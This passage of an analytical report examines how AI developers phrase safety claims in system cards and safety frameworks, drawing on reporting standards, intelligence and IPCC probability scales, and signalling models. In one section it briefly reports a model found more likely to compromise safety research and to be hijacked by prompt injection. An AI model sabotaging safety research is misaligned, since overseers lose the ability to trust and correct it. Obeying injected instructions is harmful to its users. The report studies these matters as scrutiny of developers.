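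Few of these documents resemble the leading developers' system cards. Anybody can publish a model on Hugging Face, and outside researchers write HELM's reports. The figures are also less certain than they look. Mahule's interval for the overall share, 33.5% to 42.8%, is almost exactly what 412 independent claims would produce. But each document supplied four or five claims on average, and an author who words one claim carelessly probably words others carelessly too. If claims in the same document had a moderate correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about 32% to 44%.

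Whether a claim is well supported is also separate from whether it is testable. OpenAI published the figures behind "mild uplift", so that claim would probably rate as well supported, but readers still disagree about what "mild" covers. If a developer wrote "fewer than 15% of novices would succeed" without running a trial, the claim would be testable but unsupported.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, looked at frontier documents. It compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS read the documents and did not test the models. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own methods, very large computing budgets or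 settings that customers cannot use. (At the time, outsiders could not have rerun even the simpler tests, because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.)

Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anyone who gets a lower score from the public model than Anthropic reported therefore cannot tell whether the report was wrong or the safeguard was active.

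CAISS found similar limits at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test answers during training. But it criticized Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination. CAISS studied one developer's card in detail and used the others for comparison, so its conclusion that these problems affect the whole industry is less well supported.

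It criticized Anthropic most sharply for reporting declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. In tests that Anthropic included in the card, Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and at handling conversations about self-harm.

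In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both statements can be true. If an overall score averages 50 kinds of behaviour, and one of them rises from 1% to 7% while the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 0.12 percentage points. Readers also need the starting rate to interpret "seven times", because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is much less alarming than one from 10% to 70%.

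The charge of quiet reporting is weaker for self-harm, because the card's summary disclosed the regressions. Anthropic wrote there that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" in this general area, and two sentences later it acknowledged "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. The bigger problem is that "similarly" has no stated margin. If Anthropic had written that no score fell by more than two percentage points, the claim would have been true or false depending on the size of the regressions.

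*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) covers eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, without scoring them. Samadi thought the better ones let an outsider follow the reasoning from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard and a decision to release, though long documents did not always do this. The review is one person's reading, but it agrees with Stein-Perlman's complaint that developers don't explain how they get from their results to their conclusions.

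### What the safety frameworks commit developers to

A vague threshold makes it hard to write an exact claim about whether a model has reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

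Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and the lowest score was 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall does not depend on unsolved science. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

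The low scores partly reflect the method. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company yet meets and marked down phrases such as "may consider". They scored only written commitments, so a company with good private practices but few written commitments would do badly. Rankings also vary with the method. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in this assessment but far behind it in another. The researchers disclosed that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

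One detail in their paper comes close to direct evidence of strategic vagueness. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The motive is unclear, since xAI may have decided that the draft thresholds were too low to indicate real danger.

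In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues also found that companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of a harm, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Developers can make testable capability claims without one. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has no such limit for AI research but does define a doubling of progress exactly. But without a risk threshold, a developer cannot show that its capability thresholds are set at the right level.

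*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies two further gaps. Frameworks often don't specify whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert user, and most compare a new model with existing AI instead of with people who have no AI. If novices succeeded at a task 5% of the time and five successive models each raised that rate by four percentage points, the rate would reach 25%, yet every developer could truthfully report a small increase. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

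*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes converting the companies' differing phrases into common numerical minimums and listing the evidence an auditor would need for each. It applies this approach to cyberattacks by estimating expected harm, though with substantial uncertainty about how to calibrate the estimate.

### What the proposed reporting standards require

McCaslin and colleagues drew on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies to write STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A reviewer awards one point, half a point or nothing for each of its 28 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues think a document gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The grade covers only reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a poor test that it describes thoroughly.

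Most of the criteria concern how the developer ran a test, such as the number of questions and who graded the answers. Three make the developer commit itself on what the results mean:

- Score ranges. For each important test, the developer must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or its absence, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.
- Conditions for being wrong. The developer must state which results would have changed its overall conclusion, and whether it had registered them beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party.
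- Forecasts. The developer must describe how performance might improve over the next three to six months, and when a later model might reach a threshold.

The most direct criterion asks for the conditions under which a developer's claim would be wrong. Read literally, it gives full credit even to a developer that lists these conditions but admits it never registered them. The forecast criterion is even easier to satisfy, because a developer can answer in words rather than numbers. McCaslin and colleagues cite the o3 system card, which uses the phrase "near future", as an example of a developer already doing this.

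*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting any kind of AI evaluation. Evaluators would report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The template's nearest equivalent to a condition for being wrong is its "obsolescence criteria", the changes after which a result no longer applies, such as heavy retraining of the model. These criteria don't cover what would have shown a claim to be wrong on the day of release.

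Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these nine items, from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what was tested (1.25), and lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). By these scores, the seven reports from outside evaluators averaged 0.98 and the 13 from developers averaged 0.80, so independence alone did not produce thorough reporting. Staufer and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests, and a report could score 2 for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it.

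In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper. For each claim, authors would describe the exact version of the model and the test environment, and give an uncertainty range for every number.

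Authors would also have to share the test materials, either publicly or with a confidential panel. If they did neither, they could still describe their results but could not use them to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues do not require authors to state what would refute a claim, but under their rules another laboratory could repeat the test, and a clearly different result would count against the claim. Figures also let readers catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. In one of the paper's invented examples, safety training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%.

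Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that a conference rule would lead companies to publish elsewhere by arguing that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. This may hold for research papers, but the developers in the five cases made their claims in documents they published themselves, and a conference rule would not apply to those.

### One claim graded against STREAM

OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement about o3 and biological threats is a useful test of STREAM because OpenAI published several scores with it. Four of STREAM's criteria are directly relevant to whether the statement is testable.

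| STREAM criterion | What OpenAI published for o3 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that indicate the ability or its absence | Human scores for comparison, but no score that would decide the matter | Not satisfied |
| A conclusion tied to the evidence | A verdict and its consequence (not High), but not how much each test counted | Partly satisfied |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None | Not satisfied |
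| A forecast | Models would reach High "in the near future" | Partly satisfied |

OpenAI could have met most of these requirements in a few sentences: "We will rate a model High if it beats the experts' consensus score on both the protocol test (54%) and the laboratory-knowledge test (80%) when tested with web browsing and without refusals. We registered this rule with the UK's AI Security Institute before testing. o3 beats neither score. We estimate a 60% chance that a model we release by October will beat both."

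This rule is invented, and OpenAI might have had good reasons to prefer another. But any such rule would have let readers check OpenAI's decision in July to treat ChatGPT agent as High. They could have seen whether the new model beat both scores, meaning its abilities had grown, or fell short, meaning OpenAI had changed its standard of proof.

A clear rule also needs a test that can still distinguish between models. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's makers recommend a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that would not have shown up under a rule based on the easier version.

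### How three system cards scored

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the model cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two analysts scored most tests independently, and all three researchers then settled disagreements, usually by consensus. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on its best-reported test and 8 of 22 on another. For the best-reported tests from Anthropic and Google, the figures were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were at least partly satisfied by one or more of the three cards. None of the cards satisfied the other seven, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the conclusion.

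The developers often left out different things. For versions of the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

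Reed and colleagues found Anthropic's thresholds for individual tests informative, but wanted it to state how the results would combine into a verdict. They accept that developers may want to weigh the evidence as a whole. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk than expected, which they could later revise. OpenAI already uses "indicative thresholds" internally, so it would mainly have to publish them.

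Three cards from a single season cannot represent the industry, and nobody seems to have published a comparable scoring of the 2026 cards. Whether reporting is improving is also unclear. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which the average transparency score was only 40 out of 100 and the leading developers' scores had fallen by nine points in a year. Both could be right, because the index also covers topics such as training data, and a company can describe its biology tests more fully while disclosing less about everything else.

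## Vague probability words in intelligence, climate science and experiments

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists began warning of dangers they could not measure long before AI developers did. Both groups found that readers disagreed about what words such as "possible" and "likely" meant, and both tied such words to percentages. Psychologists and political scientists have since tested how much the percentages help. Economists have studied why a speaker with something to gain may prefer a vague word even when lying carries no penalty.

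### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recounts in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

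Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds of an attack they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. No attack came in 1951. Although both members had approved the same sentence, that outcome carried 0.3 bits of surprise for the one who answered 20 to 80 and 2.3 bits for the one who answered 80 to 20.

Kent was most shaken that the board members had misunderstood each other. This was their 29th estimate, and he wondered whether they had spent months seeming to agree on judgements when they did not. Everybody in a drafting group may accept a phrase only because each person reads it differently.

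Ten years later the same problem affected a decision to use force. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

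Kent's remedy was a chart that gave each of five phrases a percentage and a margin. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and to ban expressions such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". "Possible" on its own would then alert readers to prepare for something, provided that analysts did not also use it for trivial matters. Developers' "cannot rule out" could give the same warning if they used it only where they had no estimate.

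Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that his definitions gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he defined the words. Kent conceded the second point and gave up hope of an official vocabulary. But he also suspected that analysts, who had no product to sell, had a less respectable motive for vague wording. Faced with a difficult estimate, he wrote, they "consciously or subconsciously" look for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

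### The official scales

US intelligence agencies eventually adopted a scale for probability words. According to a CIA history, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main series of reports in 1976. The current scale appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

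| Phrase | Kent's chart | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | No separate band | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely or probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | No separate band | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest phrase on the scale | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

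The same word means different things on different scales. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to a US analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so "likely" covers anything from 66% to 100%, whereas a US analyst must call a 90% chance "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues regard the IPCC's boundaries as "fuzzy" and prefer authors to give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, when they have enough information.

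The IPCC and ODNI both separate the probability of an event from the quality of the evidence. IPCC authors can rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They can also rate their overall confidence on a five-step scale. They must not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know the probability. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But ODNI did not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University reports that agencies have therefore struggled to apply the rule.

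ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. It tells them to name, where appropriate, the indicators that would change a judgement if detected. STREAM has a similar criterion on results that would have changed a developer's conclusion.

AI developers could not use either scale unchanged for catastrophic risks. Anthropic rated such risks "very low" or "low" without defining the terms. If "very low" meant the same as "very unlikely", it would allow a 10% chance under the IPCC's scale and a 20% chance under ODNI's, and few people would accept either for a catastrophe. Even the IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 1% down to zero, so it includes both one-in-a-hundred and one-in-a-million events. A scale for catastrophes would need several more bands below 1%. The existing scales are better suited to claims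 about capabilities, such as whether a model will reach a threshold within six months.

### How readers interpret the words

People may not use a scale just because it has been published. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) summarises a study in which he and his colleagues tested this on the public. They surveyed 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages and obtained almost 11,000 valid responses. Each participant read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a best estimate of the probability the authors intended, with a lower and an upper bound.

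The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the sentences as the IPCC printed them and received the table that translates words into percentages. The other saw the percentages inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

In every sample, readers placed the words closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants put one "very likely" statement at around 70%, although the IPCC uses the term to mean over 90%. Putting percentages in the sentence brought readers' estimates closer to the official ranges, narrowed their spread and made interpretations more similar across languages. For the most extreme words, it doubled the share of readers whose estimate was within the official range.

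The first group also had the table, so a glossary at the front of a system card would probably not help much. The number has to appear next to the word. Even with the number there, fewer than half of the estimates for each of the four phrases fell within the IPCC's range. Some participants may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of what they thought the IPCC meant.

The scale is part of the problem. Budescu and other colleagues asked the same participants what the four phrases meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to draw up new boundaries. About 40% of the Australian and British estimates for the IPCC sentences fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the official ones. Budescu recommended changing the boundaries and always printing a range beside the word.

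IPCC authors had mixed reactions. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported in 2014 that one of them, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding, since Kent's board members had not objected to "serious possibility" either.

If an AI developer calls a danger "very unlikely" and means a 5% chance, readers will tend to assume a higher figure and worry more than the developer intended. If it calls a danger "very likely" and means 95%, they will tend to assume a lower figure and worry less than intended. A developer that wants to inform readers accurately therefore has a reason to give the number in both cases.

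### How much accuracy the words lose

People often defend verbal estimates by saying that numbers would be arbitrary. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked how a six-in-ten chance differs from a seven-in-ten chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts, all as percentages, on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

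Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of a verbal category and measured how much this reduced accuracy. With three equal categories, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

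The table shows how much the average error grew. The set of three categories corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The set of two corresponds to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely true than not.

| Forecasters | ODNI's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
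| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding hurt the accuracy of the best forecasters most in percentage terms, because their errors were already small. If a forecaster gives an event a 97% chance and it happens, the score is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 83.3% raises the score to 0.028, about 31 times as much. A few such cases push up the superforecasters' average losses, but their median losses were also large, at 55% with three categories and 142% with two.

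These results partly support Lowenthal. Most forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy when Friedman and colleagues rounded their forecasts to ODNI's seven bands, so a developer that used seven well-defined phrases would lose little accuracy by not giving exact percentages. But a developer that reports only whether a model is above or below a threshold is using just two categories.

The study probably understates the loss from using undefined words. Nobody in the tournament wrote forecasts in words, and rounding the forecasts this way treats everyone as knowing each category's boundaries and taking the midpoint. The study therefore measures only the loss from having few categories, and leaves out the further loss when readers disagree about what the categories are, as Kent's colleagues did.

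The results may not extend to the claims that matter most for AI. Volunteers made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and every question had a clear answer. Precise forecasts were also less reliable at the extremes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the outermost of seven equal bands, the median error of forecasters as a whole fell slightly, which suggests that many of them had been overconfident. The same rounding made superforecasters considerably less accurate. Readers therefore most need to see a developer's track record when it makes an extreme estimate, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

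### Why an interested speaker may be vague without lying

The forecasters wanted to be accurate, and nobody gained if readers misjudged a risk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed sender who would like the reader's estimate to be somewhat wrong. They showed that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the ranges become more informative as the two sides' interests become more alike.

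A simple version of the model, of the kind found in Columbia University lecture slides, can be worked out by hand. Suppose that a risk can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The sender knows the exact value, while the reader knows only the range and wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible. The sender wants the reader's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth, and both know this. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the reader's estimate and the estimate they want. The sender can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true.

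Exact figures cannot work under these conditions. If the reader believed them, a sender who knew the risk was 0.6 would report 0.5. The reader would expect this and add 0.1 to every figure, so the sender would report 0.4, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

Two words can work. Suppose that the sender writes "low" for risks below some cut-off *t* and "high" for risks above it. On reading "low", the reader's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. On reading "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. The arrangement is stable only if a sender whose risk is exactly *t* has no preference between the words. The sender's ideal estimate, *t* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the reader's two estimates:

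*t* − 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = 0.7

"Low" then covers risks from 0 to 0.7, which the reader estimates at 0.35, and "high" covers risks from 0.7 to 1, which the reader estimates at 0.85. If the risk is 0.7, the sender wants the reader to estimate 0.6, which is 0.25 from both estimates. If the risk is 0.65, the sender wants an estimate of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so the sender writes "low". If the risk is 0.75, the sender wants an estimate of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so the sender writes "high". The sender therefore has no reason to use the wrong word, even though lying carries no penalty.

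A third word would not be stable. By the same calculation, each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. The two ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 fit this rule, but three ranges could fit it and add up to 1 only if the last had a negative length. With a bias of 0.05, three words are possible. With two words, the cut-off is 0.5 plus twice the bias, so it reaches 1 when the bias is 0.25. At that bias or above, the sender would always write "low", and the word would carry no information. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are, when everyone will say they are good.

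The reassuring word, "low", covers more than twice as much of the scale as the alarming word, "high". The sender calls a risk of 0.69 "low", and a reader who estimates 0.35 is far off. But readers who understand the arrangement are right on average, because the risks called "low" average 0.35. The sender gains only if readers are naive, for example if they take "low" to mean the bottom half of the scale and "high" the top half, and so estimate 0.25 and 0.75. The sender would then write "low" for risks up to 0.6, which average 0.30, and readers would underestimate them by 0.05 on average.

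Vagueness also hurts the sender when readers aren't naive. With two words, the reader's typical error (the root of the average squared error) is 0.18, and the sender's typical distance from its ideal is 0.20. If the sender could commit to reporting exact figures, these would fall to zero and 0.10, and both would be better off. But a sender whose messages cannot be checked cannot make that promise believable.

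### An experiment with lies and vagueness

In this model people lie whenever it pays, but real people often don't. In one earlier experiment, at least 39% of participants refused to tell a lie that would have benefited both sides. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, tested whether people who dislike lying would use vagueness instead.

Their participants played in pairs. A leader learned whether the value of a shared project was low, intermediate or high, each equally likely, and chose whether to contribute. The follower saw this choice but not the value, and then also chose whether to contribute. At a low value, neither player should contribute. At a high value, each gains by contributing, regardless of what the other does. At the intermediate value, both do better if both contribute, but each does even better if only the other contributes. A leader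 who admits that the value is intermediate therefore risks losing the follower's contribution.

Some leaders could send only one of three exact messages about the value. They frequently lied when it was intermediate, saying it was high. Other leaders could also name several values at once or send a blank message. They lied significantly less often about an intermediate value, and often left the message blank or said the value was "intermediate or high".

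A vague message was a sign that the value was intermediate, because leaders with a high value mostly stated it exactly. Followers could have worked this out and kept their money, but they seemed to ignore the messages or take them literally, and contributed about as often as they did when leaders could send no message.

The leaders' vagueness did little harm in this experiment, because cooperation made the players better off on average. In a system card, the same pattern would lead readers to think a model is safer than its developer knows it to be.

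### What carries over to system cards

Like the leader, a developer has more reason to avoid a false statement than a vague one, because a false figure in a system card carries more legal risk than a vague adjective. A developer with an awkward result therefore has a stronger reason to be vague than the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, who faces no penalty for giving a false number.

System cards differ from Crawford and Sobel's model in that outsiders can check some of the claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts that model with an older one in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. In the older model, sceptical readers can get developers to disclose their results. The developer with the safest result publishes it to stand out, then the next safest does the same, until only those with the worst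 results are still vague. Readers can then treat vagueness as a sign of bad results. A system card falls between the two cases, because outsiders can rerun a public benchmark but usually cannot repeat a trial on an AI model with its safeguards removed.

This inference works only if the developer has an exact result to withhold. The senders in the model and the leaders in the experiment knew the truth, but a developer often has only a few saturated tests. Kent's board didn't know what the Soviet Union would do and had no evident wish to sway readers, yet it produced a phrase that covered everything from 20% to 80%. Readers should therefore look for the pattern the leaders showed, which was to give exact figures for good news and use vague words for the rest.

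The direction of a developer's bias is also less certain than in the model, and readers who don't know the direction can't correct for it by adding 0.1. A developer may want regulators to think an AI model is safe and customers to think it is powerful, and both groups read the same document. A developer that needs support for costly safeguards might prefer to overstate a danger.

Unlike the sender in the model, developers could make exact figures more believable by building a track record over many cards or by registering decision rules before testing. In the worked example, believable exact figures would halve the typical gap between the estimate the sender wants and the one it gets, so even a developer that wants its risks to look smaller could gain from being checked.

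## Is the vagueness honest or evasive? The cases compared

No later finding clearly contradicted what the developers wrote in any of the five cases, though the reasons differ.

| Claim | Size and baseline | What would have refuted it | Later findings | A surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At most a mild uplift" (GPT-4, biology, January 2024) | Average gains over the internet alone, but no scale for "mild" | A larger GPT-4 trial with a gain clearly above about 1.9 points | Stronger models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks; nobody repeated the GPT-4 trial | No, because the findings are about other models |
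| "On the cusp", "does not yet consistently or completely", "below the thresholds of concern" (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, spring 2025) | Numerical limits only from Anthropic; baselines differ | For Sonnet 4, a repeat trial with a ratio clearly above 2.8; for the others, no agreed result | By August, developers said that newer models might help novices | Not for anyone who believed OpenAI's prediction |
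| No "definitive evidence" of High (GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, February 2026) | Neither | No test of the model | Other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Astra reached Critical | Depends on how one reads the phrase |
| "Very low" risk (Claude Opus 4.6, automated research, February 2026) | No probability; comparison with an entry-level researcher | For the ability, the model doing that job; for the risk, hardly anything | Months of use with no credible report of the ability | No |
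| "Not yet by a factor of 2" (Anthropic's research, August 2026) | A size, and a baseline without dates | A rate clearly above 2 in mid-July | METR's main estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes for some forecasters, although 1.9 fits the claim |

None of the claims included a probability, so readers had to supply their own. In the first three cases, the later evidence came from newer models. Four frontier models were released while the laboratory trial with 153 novices was running. So even a precisely worded claim may go untested unless somebody plans the test before the model is released.

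The cases differ in where the vagueness lay. In 2024 OpenAI published exact figures but summarised them with a vague word. In February 2026 it had passing scores for its three cyber tests but kept them private. Anthropic's survey was too coarse to support a precise answer, so better wording in the risk report could not have provided one. The August claim had a sharp boundary, but the public did not know how far Anthropic was from it.

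### Reasons an honest developer might be vague

Like AI developers, METR finds dangerous abilities hard to measure, though it has no models to sell. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

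Saturated tests are part of the problem. Suppose that a model with a dangerous ability always passes a certain test, and that a model without it passes nine times out of ten. A developer that gave the ability a 50% chance beforehand should raise this, after a pass, to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%

A developer that started at 10% should end at 11% after the test. The test barely changes the estimate, so the final figure is almost entirely the starting guess. "Cannot rule out" describes this situation fairly, whereas a figure such as "53%" looks like a measurement.

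But a developer can publish a guess and call it a guess. It could write that the test barely changed its view and that it puts the chance between 10% and 50%. METR did much the same when it gave a range for the speed-up at Anthropic.

Developers also have to act as if they had estimated how likely a model is to have an ability. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a model that has the ability, it is worth adding whenever the chance that the model has it is above 1%. A developer that leaves the safeguard out is acting as though the chance is lower. Quite possibly nobody at the company has done this calculation, so the implied figure needn't be a hidden estimate, but outsiders can reasonably ask whether the company would defend it.

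Exact figures can mislead too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, has argued that this need not mean a similar speed-up in research. Suppose engineers now finish 1.8 times as many projects and write 4.4 times as much code for each, because code takes less effort to write. They would merge about eight times as much code (1.8 × 4.4), but their work would be less than twice as fast. In that case, a reader who thought "8×" meant the speed of research would be further from the truth than one who had only read "significantly faster".

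Anthropic qualified its lines-of-code figure by explaining that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the figure almost certainly overstated the true gain. Readers therefore know what the number counts and in which direction it errs, which they could not have learned from a vague adjective.

There are good reasons to keep some of these details secret, but not others. If Google had named the stages that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get users through, attackers would have learned where to look for other help. The causes of Anthropic's speed-up could show rivals where to invest. Even the news that a doubling is possible might encourage them to race, although Anthropic had already told them in August that AI was making its research significantly faster. These reasons don't apply to OpenAI's passing score on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, because knowing the score wouldn't help anyone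 break into a system. Nor do they apply to the range of possible marks in Anthropic's planning trial, or to success rates for stages that Google left unnamed.

Some hedges have also made developers more careful. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards because it could not rule out danger, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. If critics had insisted on a proven claim first, the safeguards would have come later or not at all. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development when it could not rule out Critical. (The hedge did not survive retelling: a headline in X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) had the model crossing the threshold.)

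This is a strong argument for acting on weak evidence, but a developer can do that and still give an estimate. A developer that wrote "We think there is a 30% chance that the model is High, and we are adding the safeguards" would take the same precautions. A hedge also protects people only if the developer adds safeguards because of it. OpenAI's evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was no better than its evidence about the model's cyber ability, but it left out the safeguards for autonomy.

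### Criticism that rewards silence

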